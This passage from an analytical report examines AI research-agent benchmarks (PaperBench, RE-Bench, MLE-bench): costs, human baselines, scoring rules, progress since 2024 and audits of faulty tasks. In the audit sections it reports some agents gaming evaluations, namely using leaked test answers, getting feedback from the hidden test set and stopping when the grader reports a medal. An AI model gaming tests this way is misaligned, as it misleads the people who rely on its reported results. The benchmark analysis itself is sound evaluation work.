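A 12-hour run of o1 cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20, before grading. To reduce the cost, Starace and colleagues also released PaperBench Code-Dev, which uses only the Code Development criteria. Nobody runs the submission, so the agent doesn't need a GPU. They expected this version to halve the cost of running the agent, and grading costs only about $10 per paper.

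Code-Dev scores are much higher than full scores. With the iterative scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test. Code-Dev scores are also a poor guide to full scores. For o1, the only model with a published comparison, the correlation between the two was 0.48, which means Code-Dev scores account for about 23% of the variation in full scores.

This is a problem because several later claims of expert performance are based on Code-Dev scores. *DeepCode* (2025) reports an average of 75.9% on the three human-baseline papers, compared with 72.4% for the best human attempts, which is the humans' score for code alone in the table above. In *ReproAgent* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues report a score of 73.7% on all 20 papers for their own system, but warn that generated code can run and produce plausible results while leaving out key parts of the paper's method. Code-Dev depends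 on the judge to notice such omissions by reading the code, which is where the judge is least reliable.

Some researchers save more money by using only five papers, which makes the average sensitive to any one of them. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tested whether agents did better with a library of techniques and code from related papers. With o3-mini in the basic scaffold, the average rose by 6.7 points, but one paper's score rose by 24.3 points and another's fell slightly. The 24.3-point gain accounts for nearly three quarters of the average improvement.

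### The ceiling of a known result

To score 100%, a submission must do everything in the rubric and obtain the results that the paper reported. A better result can't earn extra marks. Suppose an agent working on the invented paper replaces the published training rule with a better one it has found. The agent would fail the criterion for implementing the paper's rule and lose 30% of the marks, however accurate its classifier was.

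An agent could also lose marks for a correct implementation if the paper's improvement came from an undocumented bug in the authors' code. The agent's results might then show no improvement and fail the Result Match criterion. The organisers reduced this risk by working with the authors, and they look for the same general trends instead of identical numbers. But the rubrics still treat the published findings as correct, while in ordinary science a failed replication can be a valuable result.

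The highest score achievable in practice is also probably below 100%, but nobody knows by how much. The papers' original code has bugs and gaps, and it lacks the reproduce.sh script that PaperBench requires. Judge errors could lower the score further. If leading models levelled off at 85%, the missing 15 points might reflect the models' mistakes, unreasonable criteria or correct work that the judge had failed.

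Models may also approach the ceiling by recalling code they saw in training. Almost all of the 20 papers have code online, and the ban on opening it during the test doesn't prevent this. Starace and colleagues thought the models tested at launch were probably unaffected because the papers were recent, but they expected contamination to become a problem for later models. Salunkhe and colleagues designed their test so that researchers can rebuild it every year from new papers.

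## What counts as expert level in RE-Bench, and how sound are human baselines?

On PaperBench, whether o1 or the human experts scored higher depended on how long they had worked. RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, compares people and agents under several time limits.

### A scale fixed by two solutions

RE-Bench has seven tasks, and METR intended each to take an expert about eight hours. The tasks are open-ended, and almost any solution can be improved. A high score requires experimentation, programming skill and efficient use of computing power.

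Each task comes with working code that the person or agent has to improve. METR scores this starting code 0 and the reference solution, which an expert spent much more than eight hours writing, 1. If the starting code takes 100 seconds to run and the reference solution takes 10, a program that takes 55 seconds scores 0.5 on a simple linear scale. A program that takes one second scores 1.1, so scores on such a scale can exceed the reference solution's.

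METR's experts averaged 0.64 after eight hours. A model that scores 0.7 has beaten that average but not the score of the expert who had much longer. Either score could reasonably be called expert level.

On most RE-Bench tasks, the agent can run a scoring program at any time to see its current score. MLE-bench's agents get no such feedback. Starace and colleagues left such a program out of PaperBench because no automatic score could cover everything involved in reproducing a paper. Instant feedback rewards quick trial and error, which suits agents because they write code much faster than people and don't get bored.

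The 61 experts came from the professional networks of METR's staff, applicants for research jobs at METR and graduate programmes. METR matched them to tasks in their own areas and asked them to reach a good score within two hours and the best score they could by the end of eight. METR later acknowledged that these two goals may have conflicted. Someone with eight hours might spend the first two reading and planning, while someone with only two would go straight for a quick improvement. The experts' scores may therefore be too low at both two and eight hours.

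### Best-of-k, or many short tries

METR rarely let an agent spend a long time budget in one continuous session. It usually used best-of-k, in which the agent makes k separate short attempts and only the highest score counts. In its tests of DeepSeek's models, METR made two 30-minute runs for each hour of the budget, so a four-hour result came from eight runs.

METR similarly used the better of two experts' eight-hour runs to represent 16 hours of human work, and the best of four to represent 32 hours. The expert scores for those longer budgets are therefore estimates.

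An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a single 30-minute try by an agent scores 0.2 with a probability of 60%, 0.4 with a probability of 30% and 0.6 with a probability of 10%. The average is 0.30. With k tries, the chance that none of them reaches 0.6 is 0.9^k, and the chance that they all score 0.2 is 0.6^k. The expected best score is then

0.6 − 0.2 × 0.9^k − 0.2 × 0.6^k

Suppose also that the experts have achieved nothing after half an hour and average 0.25 after two hours. After eight hours, half of them score 0.40 and the other half 0.88, for an average of 0.64, the same as METR's real experts.

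| Time budget | Agent's tries | Agent's expected best score | Experts' score | How the experts' score arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 | Average |
| 2 hours | 4 | 0.44 | 0.25 | Average |
| 8 hours | 16 | 0.56 | 0.64 | Average |
| 16 hours | 32 | 0.59 | 0.76 | Better of two 8-hour runs |
| 32 hours | 64 | 0.60 | 0.85 | Best of four 8-hour runs |

The same agent is well ahead of the human experts at two hours and behind them at eight. Its score levels off because each try lasts half an hour, and more tries can't beat the best result possible in that time. Longer tries might get past that limit, and METR gave o1 two hours for each one.

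Keeping the best try is fair when the agent can see its score, as it can on most RE-Bench tasks, but it works badly when the result depends on luck. METR left one of the seven tasks, a small experiment on scaling laws (rules that predict how a model improves as it grows), out of its main comparison because models often did well on it by happening to pick good numbers. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right, at least one of 32 guesses will be right about 81% of the time.

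Best-of-k is a less natural stand-in for longer human work. Two people working eight hours each must both read the task and learn the code, whereas one person with 16 hours does this once and can build on the results of the first eight. But one person may stay stuck on a bad approach, while a second person starts afresh. METR acknowledges that the method may misjudge what people could do with more time. The estimates also depend on very few runs. With about ten runs per task, a random draw of four has a 40% chance of including the best one.

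### Why expert level depends on the clock

Starace and colleagues point out that in RE-Bench's first results, as in o1's on PaperBench, agents led early and people overtook them with more time.

Almost any expert will fail if the time limit is short enough. *VeriWeb* (2025), which describes a test of long research tasks on the web, treats human performance as close to perfect because human experts wrote all the answers, typically in sessions of one to two hours. But when the researchers gave people 12 minutes per task, roughly what the agents needed, nobody completed any. An agent that finished a few tasks in 12 minutes would do better than people under the same limit but still much worse than people given a few hours.

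Models also differ in how much they can do in an hour. In METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 needed 16 hours per task to do about as well as o1 did in one hour. METR warned that its results depended on how fast the hosting company could run the model, since a slow connection uses up the agent's time. Effort can also be measured in tokens (pieces of text), and *BixBench3* (2026), a computational biology benchmark, reports that the average RE-Bench run uses 29 million input tokens. Counting tokens removes the effect of a slow host, but it can't be used to compare models with people.

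These details matter when reading METR's percentiles. DeepSeek-R1 performed like an expert at the 28th percentile, four points above the older DeepSeek-V3, but it had 16 hours per task while DeepSeek-V3 had eight.

Later studies disagree about how much agents gain from extra time. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write training tasks for other models, raised Kimi K3's time limit from 45 to 180 minutes. The agent's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, so a 45-minute test alone would have badly underestimated it. Its score improved most on the kind of task it had done worst on, from 0.06 to 0.44.

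In *ReX-MLE* (2025), a benchmark built from medical imaging competitions, giving agents 72 hours instead of 24 barely helped most of them. In a contest to find damaged tissue after a stroke, one agent rose to the 25th percentile of human entrants and the others stayed at the bottom. The main exception was a simpler contest to judge the quality of CT scans, where the same agent reached the 83rd percentile.

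*Into the Unknown* (2026) found no link between running time and quality in 135 submissions by nine agents working on open research problems. The correlation was close to zero even when the researchers compared each agent only with itself. GPT-5.6-Sol had the shortest median run, at 2.9 hours, and met the most grading criteria, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro took a median of 19.5 hours and was among the weakest. This is weaker evidence about time limits than the other two studies provide, because nobody assigned the agents different limits. An agent may run longer because it is stuck, and harder papers might both take longer and produce worse work.

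The first RE-Bench agents led the human experts early and then fell behind. That pattern was specific to those models and scaffolds, so we can't use it to predict how much progress a 2026 model will make in its eighth hour.

### Turning a score into a pass

RE-Bench's continuous scores show how far an agent is from the experts. Many later reports convert these scores to pass or fail, which requires a pass mark.

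Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, needed a pass mark to calculate METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They rated every RE-Bench task at eight hours. For each task, the pass mark was the average score of the human runs that lasted between seven and nine hours. An agent that made real progress but scored just below that average counted as a complete failure.

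METR had used a different rule a month earlier. In its DeepSeek-V3 report, it counted a score of 0.8 or more as a success for every task in a collection that included RE-Bench, and acknowledged that this was probably too strict for some tasks and too lenient for others. A run that scored 0.7 would fail under that rule but pass under the later one on any task where the experts averaged 0.64.

When the pass mark is the experts' average score, many experts fail, as half do in the invented example. A human pass rate of 100% is therefore the wrong comparison for Claude Opus 4.6's 97% in Stanford AIMS Lab's dataset, which comes from METR's time-horizon logs. If the pass marks are still those Kwa and colleagues describe, the model reaches the average expert's eight-hour score much more reliably than individual experts do.

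The average is uncertain because it comes from about ten runs per task. If half of all experts would score 0.40 and half 0.88, the true average would be 0.64, but a sample of ten would often contain six or seven of one kind. About one time in nine, the split would be 8 to 2 or more uneven, and the pass mark would be 0.50 or lower, or 0.78 or higher. These errors partly cancel out across tasks, so the overall comparison is more reliable than the result on any single task.

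### Who is the expert?

Highly skilled people in a human baseline may still lack knowledge that matters for the task. Kwa and colleagues tested this by giving the same small, real jobs on METR's own software to the code's maintainers and to contractors of the kind METR hired for its baselines. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

One of the jobs was to add simple comments to ten files. The maintainers needed less than five minutes, and a contractor needed more than an hour and a half. The models failed all 30 attempts. Some contractors didn't know the project's tools. The models had trouble with the wider context of the code rather than with the tools. With only five jobs, the exact ratios mean little, but with a gap this large, a model that looks slower than the maintainers could easily look faster than the contractors.

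RE-Bench reduces this problem because its tasks are self-contained. Its experts had the right general training but were new to the particular problem, as were the agents. That makes the comparison fair but limits what we can conclude from it, because a researcher who has spent two years on one training method would probably do better on that method than someone who first saw it that morning.

Hiring can also raise a baseline. Kwa and colleagues think their experts were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they averaged about five years of relevant experience. Models may therefore be better relative to ordinary engineers than METR's figures suggest.

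### Motivation, tools and cost

People in a paid test respond to how it pays them. For HCAST, its collection of shorter software tasks, METR paid people bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others, and encouraged them to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time. Kwa and colleagues saw some people abandon tasks that seemed well within their abilities. The researchers used only 286 successful attempts, out of about 460 total attempts, to estimate how long the tasks take.

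Leaving out failed attempts could bias the estimates. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish in two hours, and two give up after three hours but would have needed six. The successful attempts average two hours, but the average for the whole group would have been four. A model that succeeds on this task would get credit for two hours of human work instead of four. RE-Bench avoids this problem by giving everyone the same eight hours and measuring how far they get. But its baselines still depend on people trying hard for the full eight hours, without the prize money or public ranking that Kaggle's entrants had.

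The choice of tools matters at least as much. METR let people use AI assistants on RE-Bench, as PaperBench did, but in METR's baselines for shorter tasks people could only look things up on the internet. The 0.64 is therefore the score of experts with 2024 chatbots, and experts without AI help might have scored lower. Experts with late-2026 assistants would probably score much higher, since they could have an agent do the whole task and then spend the day improving its answer.

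A human baseline without AI assistance stays comparable for longer and is better for testing whether a model can replace a person. An AI-assisted baseline is better for testing whether a model adds anything to what researchers can already do, but it goes out of date with every new model.

Most of these weaknesses would shrink with more people and longer runs, but both are expensive. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 human runs totaling 2,529 hours. They value an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, based on a Google engineer's pay. At that rate, those runs would cost about $363,000, and RE-Bench's 71 eight-hour runs would cost about $82,000. These sums illustrate the scale, not what METR paid. Replacing the 32-hour estimates with real runs would cost about $4,600 per person per task, excluding computing power.

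More than 80% of the successful agent runs in the same study cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost. If people and agents had equal budgets instead of equal time, most of these agents could make at least ten attempts for the price of one human attempt. Comparing them over equal time can therefore understate what an employer would get from an agent for the same money.

### The average expert or the best one?

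RE-Bench usually compares agents with the average expert, whereas PaperBench used the best of three expert attempts and MLE-bench uses a place near the top of a leaderboard. If each expert attempt is equally likely to get one of the invented scores, 0.40 or 0.88, the average is 0.64 but the expected best of three is 0.82. An agent that scores 0.70 would then beat the experts by RE-Bench's standard but not by PaperBench's.

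Either choice can be reasonable. A company deciding whether to give routine experiments to an agent would want to compare it with a typical employee. Someone worried that AI will speed up AI research might care more about the best researchers, because a few of them may account for much of the progress. But organisers should score agents and people the same way. If the agent gets the best of 16 tries and the people get an average, the comparison favours the agent, even when the total hours are equal.

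Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, developers should justify summarising the human scores with anything other than the average or the measure they used for the model. They should also state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and how the human test differed from the AI test.

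Developers have been slow to report such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three developers included some of the recommended information, but they reported many details inconsistently and a few not at all. The tests covered biology and chemistry, but the same questions apply to machine learning.

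### Is an imperfect baseline better than none?

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) argues that a surprising number of tests claim to measure human-like performance without any data from humans, and calls for larger samples that other researchers can replicate. In its own study, people who answered questions from several common tests often disagreed with the supposedly correct answers. RE-Bench does fairly well by this standard because it recorded what real experts did, but ten runs per task is not a large sample.

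*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that beating people is the wrong goal. It grants that contests between AI and people have driven rapid progress, but argues that the focus on replacing people has serious limits and risks. This is a good argument against making human replacement the main aim of AI development. It is weaker against RE-Bench, because safety rules about AI doing a researcher's job depend on comparing AI with human researchers.

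An imperfect human baseline is usually better than the alternatives. *STREAM* accepts earlier models' scores or expert judgement when a human comparison isn't feasible, provided that the developer explains why. Earlier models' scores show whether a new model has improved, but not whether it has reached the level of a researcher. Expert judgement can address that, but it relies on opinion rather than measured human performance.

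Human baselines also need to be more accurate when a model's performance is closer to the experts'. DeepSeek-V3 was far below the typical expert, so moderate errors in the experts' scores would not have made it look like a leading researcher. A rough baseline was therefore good enough for METR's reassuring conclusions about weak models in early 2025, but it is much less adequate for deciding exactly when a strong model has caught up.

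### What a claim to match experts must specify

METR's summary that DeepSeek-R1 performed like an expert at the 28th percentile is more precise than most claims of this kind, but interpreting it requires knowing who the experts were and how they and the agent were tested. The agent was DeepSeek-R1 in the AIDE scaffold, with DeepSeek-V3 giving feedback on its attempts. For each of six tasks, it had 16 hours, split into 30-minute runs, and kept its best result. The experts were mostly people METR knew or might have hired, together with graduate students. They were new to the problems and could use AI assistants, and none of their recorded runs was planned to last more than eight hours.

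A careful claim would give all of that, along with the number of people per task, the margin of error, whether the experts' score was an average or a best result, and the time the experts had at the point of comparison, which METR's one-sentence summary leaves out. Other researchers can check a claim such as "the agent's best of 16 half-hour tries beat the average of ten experts after eight hours, on tasks with automatic scoring", whereas "the agent matches human experts" could be true at two hours but false at eight.

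## How fast have scores reached expert level since 2024?

The best agents on RE-Bench went from just below the average expert to above the reference solution in about a year. MLE-bench's any-medal rate roughly quadrupled between October 2024 and August 2026. PaperBench scores rose much more slowly, and two strong agents that attempted all 20 papers in April 2026 still scored below the human baseline.

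OpenAI's public leaderboard for MLE-bench has paused submissions, according to a notice of 24 April cited in an entry submitted in May (warlockee, 2026, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*). The developers of another agent are waiting for new rules before they update their entry (BenMyoung, *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*). Later scores therefore come from developers' own papers, mainly *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab; *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026), from the company Sapient Intelligence; and *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), from Google and Johns Hopkins University. Each title is also the name of the system.

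The most useful recent source for PaperBench is *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, in which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built called AiScientist. The RE-Bench figures come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Benchmark | Date | Score | Agent | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench (no overall expert score) | October 2024 | 17.1% | o1-preview in AIDE | 24 hours, standard A10 GPU |
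| | May 2025 | 31.6% | o3 in AIRA-dojo | 24 hours, faster GPU |
| | October 2025 | 39.6% | GPT-5 in Operand Quant | 24 hours, standard A10 GPU |
| | December 2025 | 56.4% | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in ML-Master 2.0 | 24 hours, two GPUs |
| | January 2026 | 61.3% | Gemini 3 Pro in PiEvolve | 24 hours, faster GPU |
| | February 2026 | 77.8% | Disarray, using four models | 24 hours, flagged for leakage |
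| | August 2026 | 70.2% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash in ScienceFlow | 24 hours, up to two GPUs |
| | August 2026 | 80.0% | Praxist | One run |
| | November 2026 | 70.7% | Gemini 3.5 Flash in Pro² Agent | 24 hours, faster GPU, one run |
| PaperBench (human baseline 41.4%, on three papers) | April 2025 | 24.4% | o1 in the iterative scaffold | 12 hours per paper |
| | April 2026 | 33.7% | GLM-5 in AiScientist | 24 hours per paper |
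| RE-Bench (experts 0.64 after eight hours, reference solution 1) | End of 2024 | 0.61 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | |
| | End of 2025 | 1.13 | Gemini 3 Pro | Five of the seven tasks |

The leaderboard lists 17.1% for the launch system, slightly higher than the 16.9% that Chan and colleagues published. The leakage flag marks entries whose developers acknowledged using information that reveals test answers.

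### MLE-bench sped up, then slowed

MLE-bench has no overall expert score because no human has entered all 75 competitions under its rules. The closest equivalent is a medal in each competition. In December 2025, unflagged agents won medals in more than half of their attempts for the first time.

The best unflagged score rose by 14.5 points in the seven months to May 2025, or 2.0 points a month. It then rose by 29.7 points in under eight months, or 3.9 a month, reaching 61.3% in January 2026. In February, an agent called MLEvolve matched that score in 12 hours instead of 24. Excluding Praxist, the best 24-hour score rose by only 9.4 points between January and November, or 0.9 a month.

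Some slowing is normal near the top of a scale because the remaining competitions are harder. Measuring progress by the odds of a medal (medals divided by misses) partly corrects for this. The odds grew 3.4-fold between May 2025 and January 2026, then 1.5-fold over the next ten months, so the scale alone probably doesn't explain the slowdown.

The choice of models might have held down the scores of ScienceFlow and Pro² Agent. ScienceFlow ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Pro² Agent did its coding with Gemini 3.5 Flash, supervised by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both Flash models are built to be quick and cheap. Li and colleagues also ran a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, which has no features specific to Kaggle. That combination won 55 medals, or 73.3%. Praxist itself won 60, or 80.0%. Counting that score would put the pace in 2026 at roughly 2.5 points a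 month, faster than in the first months after launch.

Praxist's 80.0% comes from one run, in which the system repeatedly revised its solutions using scores from an external evaluator. The result is comparable with the others only if that evaluator scored solutions on held-back training data and not the test set. Chen, Peng and colleagues call their 76.0% in 48 hours the highest score reported on the full benchmark. They exclude systems that used feedback from the test set, and they don't list Praxist among the systems they compared.

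The total also hides large differences between the easy and hard competitions.

| Agent | Low complexity | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, October 2024 | 35.9% | 8.5% | 11.7% | 17.1% |
| AIRA-dojo, May 2025 | 55.0% | 22.0% | 21.7% | 31.6% |
| PiEvolve, January 2026 | 80.3% | 58.8% | 40.0% | 61.3% |
| Disarray, February 2026 (flagged) | 90.9% | 72.8% | 71.1% | 77.8% |
| ScienceFlow, August 2026 | 80.3% | 74.6% | 44.4% | 70.2% |

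MLE-bench Lite, which has 22 low-complexity tasks, is saturated for specialised agents, at least by medal rate alone. The leading unflagged scores are nearly identical. PiEvolve, MLEvolve, ScienceFlow and two others all scored 80.3% (53 medals in 66 attempts), and AiScientist won one more medal, for 81.8%.

The full benchmark is not saturated. About nine tenths of the gain from PiEvolve to ScienceFlow came from the medium group. On the 15 hardest competitions, the difference between 40.0% and 44.4% is two medals in 45 attempts. Disarray's lead over the unflagged agents is largest on these 15, so its flag matters most where progress has otherwise been slowest.

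The May entry from warlockee shows that a high Lite score can mislead. It lists 20 medals out of 22, or 90.9%, for a single run of an agent called Orze. But the 22 tasks leave out the official taxi fare task, on which Orze won no medal, and include a beginners' competition about a fictional spaceship, on which it won gold. warlockee blames the taxi result on a grading error. On the official list, Orze would have 19 medals, or 86.4%.

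Some competitions went a long time without any agent winning a medal. One is AI4Code, in which entrants work out the original order of the cells in a programming notebook. A commenter on BenMyoung's submission checked 190 AI4Code entries and found that no other agent had scored above 0.836, below the 0.853 needed for a bronze medal. BenMyoung's Cobra Agent scored 0.855 to 0.861. The commenter also noticed that Cobra's published code shared six design choices with the winning human solution from 2022, which the model might have learned in training.

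### Better models, better scaffolds or more computing power?

Results from R&D-Agent, one scaffold on the leaderboard, can be used to roughly split the early gains between scaffold and model. In May 2025, R&D-Agent with o1-preview won medals in 22.4% of attempts, compared with 17.1% for the same model in AIDE. That September, R&D-Agent with GPT-5 won medals in 35.1% of attempts, in 12 hours instead of 24.

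| Step | Change in medal rate | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, from AIDE to R&D-Agent | +5.3 points | Mainly the scaffold |
| R&D-Agent, from o1-preview to GPT-5 | +12.7 points | Mainly the model |

By this calculation, the newer model accounts for about 70% of the 18-point gain and the scaffold for 30%. The split is approximate because the developers may have improved R&D-Agent between the two entries, and a different scaffold might have gained more or less from GPT-5. A smaller model upgrade, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised MLEvolve's score by only 4 points, from 61.3% to 65.3%. None of that gain came from the low-complexity tasks, where it scored 80.3% with both models.

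Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, studied the scaffold more systematically. They treated an agent as a search through possible solutions and varied its search strategy and its operators. The search strategy determines which earlier solution the agent returns to. The agent might always take the best one so far, explore a tree of alternatives, or keep a population of solutions and generate new ones from it. The operators are the kinds of edit that turn one solution into the next, such as fixing a bug or trying an improvement. Their best combination raised the medal rate on Lite from 39.6% to 47.7%. Neither part could explain high performance alone, because a good search strategy also needs operators that produce useful edits.

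More recent comparisons find even larger effects. Chen, Peng and colleagues compared Pro² Agent, which studies what is likely to limit performance and then designs experiments to test its ideas, with a simple coding loop that used the same models and tools. Within each agent's first five evaluated solutions, Pro² Agent won medals on 66.7% of the Lite tasks and the simple loop on 30.3%. These figures measure only early progress, and the simple loop might catch up over the rest of the 24 hours, since it can try many more solutions.

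*ScienceFlow* reports that its scaffold's Lite score fell from 80.3% to 66.7% when its developers removed the mechanism for returning to earlier saved work, and to 69.7% when they removed the controller that decides which jobs run. AiScientist lost 31.8 points when Chen, Chen and colleagues removed the shared files through which its parts communicate. Such tests show that a part matters to that system, but they can exaggerate what a scaffold adds over a plain agent. Without its shared files, AiScientist scored 50.0%, below the 68.2% that GPT-5.5 scored in Codex, OpenAI's general coding tool.

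These results are hard to reconcile with Brilliantov and colleagues' finding that elaborate scaffolds don't significantly improve recent models' scores once the models can open files and run code. Differences in model strength may partly explain the conflict. Several of the biggest scaffold gains involve cheaper models, while Claude Opus 4.8 in a general coding tool already beats every unflagged entry on the leaderboard.

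The medal rate may understate how much a scaffold matters. Praxist won only five more medals than Claude Code but 15 more golds, 49 against 34. Its models cost $3,054, or about $51 per medal, while Claude Code's cost $38,370, or about $698 per medal. Each system ran only once, so luck could explain part of the medal difference, but it is much less likely to explain a twelvefold difference in cost.

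The first year's rise from 17.1% to 39.6% came without bigger machines for the agents' experiments, though the models themselves may have used more computing power for reasoning. *Operand Quant* (2025) reports the 39.6% score with the standard 24 hours and the standard A10 machine, and OpenAI's benchmark team verified the result. At the time, no published agent had scored higher on any hardware.

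Since then, nearly all the leading entries have used faster GPUs, and some have used two. ScienceFlow's score falls from 70.2% to 63.6% if its medals count only on tasks where it used a single GPU. Limiting it to one GPU throughout would probably lower the score by less, because the agent could have planned differently and still won some of those medals. Pro² Agent won 53 medals in 24 hours and 57 in 48, again with one run each. That gain of four is only slightly larger than the variation between ScienceFlow's three identical runs, which won 54, 53 and 51 medals.

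### PaperBench remained below the human baseline in April 2026

Chen, Chen and colleagues ran the full version of PaperBench and reported scores of 29.5% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, 30.5% for AiScientist with Gemini 3 Flash, and 33.7% for AiScientist with GLM-5. The highest score is 9.3 points above o1's a year earlier, a gain of 0.8 points a month.

The gap between the agents' scores and the human baseline of 41.4% is uncertain because the baseline covers only three papers, while the agents attempted 20. AiScientist's scores with GLM-5 ranged from 8.3% to 61.1%, averaging 56% on its three best papers and 11% on its three worst. A fair comparison would use the same three papers for agents and humans. The humans also had 48 hours, while the agents had 24, and each human score was the best of three attempts.

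The judge has changed as well. Chen, Chen and colleagues graded with GPT-5.4, which cost about $832 for the 20 papers, while OpenAI had used o3-mini. In their tests, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 19.3% and 22.6% in the two scaffolds from OpenAI's launch tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had scored 21.0% and 24.4% a year earlier, each in its better scaffold. The newer models are probably better at this work, so GPT-5.4 may be a stricter judge. If it is, the agents have improved by more than 0.8 points a month.

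On PaperBench, agents have passed the human score only on Code-Dev, the code-only version. The April results on the full test predate GPT-6 and the other leading models of late 2026. Of the three benchmarks, PaperBench most needs new data, ideally from a current model on the three papers that people attempted.

The newer *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) has 93 reproduction tasks from several scientific fields. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59.1% of the marks but passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks (14.0%). It scored 72.7% for modelling, 69.4% for execution and 52.8% for validating the scientific result, a pattern also seen in PaperBench. The 59.1% can't be compared with PaperBench's 41.4%, because the papers and the grading are different. By contrast, Salunkhe and colleagues consider CORE-Bench, which supplies the authors' code, effectively saturated.

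### RE-Bench passed both of its expert marks in 2025

At the end of 2024, the best score on RE-Bench was 0.61, slightly below the experts' average of 0.64 after eight hours. A year later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13, above the reference solution. That result covers only five of the seven tasks, and the experts' average on those five may differ from 0.64. But the margin is large enough that agents had very probably passed the typical expert working for eight hours. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

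Some forecasters expected this rise. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people, run from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which the median forecast for the best RE-Bench score at the end of 2025 was 1.1. The respondents were unusually bullish about AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They still underestimated progress on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (they forecast 62%, and the result was 82%), and overestimated it on the programming test SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%). Their accuracy on RE-Bench is therefore weak evidence that they could forecast the next year equally well.

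Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 on RE-Bench's continuous scale was still well below the highest possible average. Epoch AI estimates that maximum at about 1.82, based on separate estimates for the seven tasks that range from 1.25 to 2.53. For five tasks, the maximum could be between 1.54 and 2.03, depending on which five are included. Some of the survey's respondents had forecast scores above 1.82, apparently without considering that the tasks had a limit.

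Claude Opus 4.6 scores 97% on the pass-or-fail version, so that version is close to its ceiling. A continuous score for the same model would show how far it exceeds the reference solution, but the 1.13 continuous score is now a year old.

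## What do audits find in benchmarks that models have nearly solved?

MLE-bench's maintainers publish a list of known faults in 11 of the 75 competitions. Each competition accounts for 1.3 percentage points of the any-medal rate, and leading agents are often less than two points apart, so a few faulty tasks could change their ranking.

| Fault | Competitions | Share of the any-medal rate |
|---|---|---|
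| The agent's files reveal test answers | Gesture recognition, smartphone positioning, kidney images, pizza requests | 5.3 points |
| Top and median human scores nearly coincide | Toxic comments, two practice contests with tabular data | 4.0 points |
| Other errors in preparing the data | Speech commands, neutrino detection, catheter X-rays, molecular interactions | 5.3 points |

Five of the 11 competitions are also among the 22 in MLE-bench Lite, where they make up 22.7 points of the score. Of those five, only the pizza contest leaks answers.

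### Leaked answers and crowded leaderboards

Brilliantov and colleagues explain that the answers to the gesture contest leaked because the preparation script copied an archive of labelled recordings into the test set unchanged. A developer discovered the mistake after an agent got a perfect score. In the kidney contest, MLE-bench gives agents annotation files that Kaggle's own test set did not contain.

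A leak doesn't raise the score of an agent that doesn't use it. In the pizza contest, entrants predict whether a stranger will grant an online request for a free pizza, but one column names the giver and so reveals whether the request was granted. The score is the chance that a model ranks a successful request above an unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5 and using the leaked column gives a perfect 1. The agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) scored 0.798, so it evidently did not use the column, but it still won silver. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists the gold cut-off, set by the team in tenth place, as 0.979. The large gap between these scores suggests that some of the human entrants had found a leak.

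Crowded leaderboards cause a different problem. When good and average entries differ in the third or fourth decimal place, luck in training a model can decide who gets a medal. In one of the tabular contests, 1,152 teams competed and the gold cut-off is 0.99823 on the same kind of scale. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* measures how far each gold cut-off lies between a do-nothing score and a perfect one. The cut-off is 99.65% of the way for this contest, but only 10% for a contest about which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Luck makes scores noisier, but agents can lose medals this way as easily as win them. Orze, the agent that warlockee entered, won gold on the other two crowded contests but no medal on the one with 1,152 teams.

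Two leaderboard entries, Disarray (77.8%) and LoongFlow (62.7%), are flagged for acknowledged use of leaked test answers. According to warlockee, Disarray was flagged for test-set feedback, meaning that the agent received information about its hidden score while it was still working. Such feedback can help in all 75 competitions, while the leaky files can help in only four. In the experiments described earlier, choosing the final submission by its hidden score alone added 9 to 13 points. That could account for much of Disarray's 16-point lead over the best unflagged agents of the time.

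An entry without a flag may not be clean, because the flag depends on what developers disclose and how the maintainers classify it. Leeroo has no flag, although its developers say that it stops as soon as MLE-bench's grading program reports a medal, which prevents later changes from losing the medal. New entrants must now declare that their agent receives no signals from the test set. Li and colleagues avoid comparing their results with the leaderboard, because its entries follow different conventions.

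The maintainers have postponed repairs so that old and new scores stay comparable, and they plan a corrected second version. Until then, entrants must include the faulty competitions. Brilliantov and colleagues made small repairs to four of the tasks, changing only the files that agents receive and leaving the test examples and answers as they were. Three of the repairs remove leaks, and the fourth makes its task easier by restoring the structures of the test molecules, which agents need to predict how the atoms interact.

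### The CORE-Bench audit

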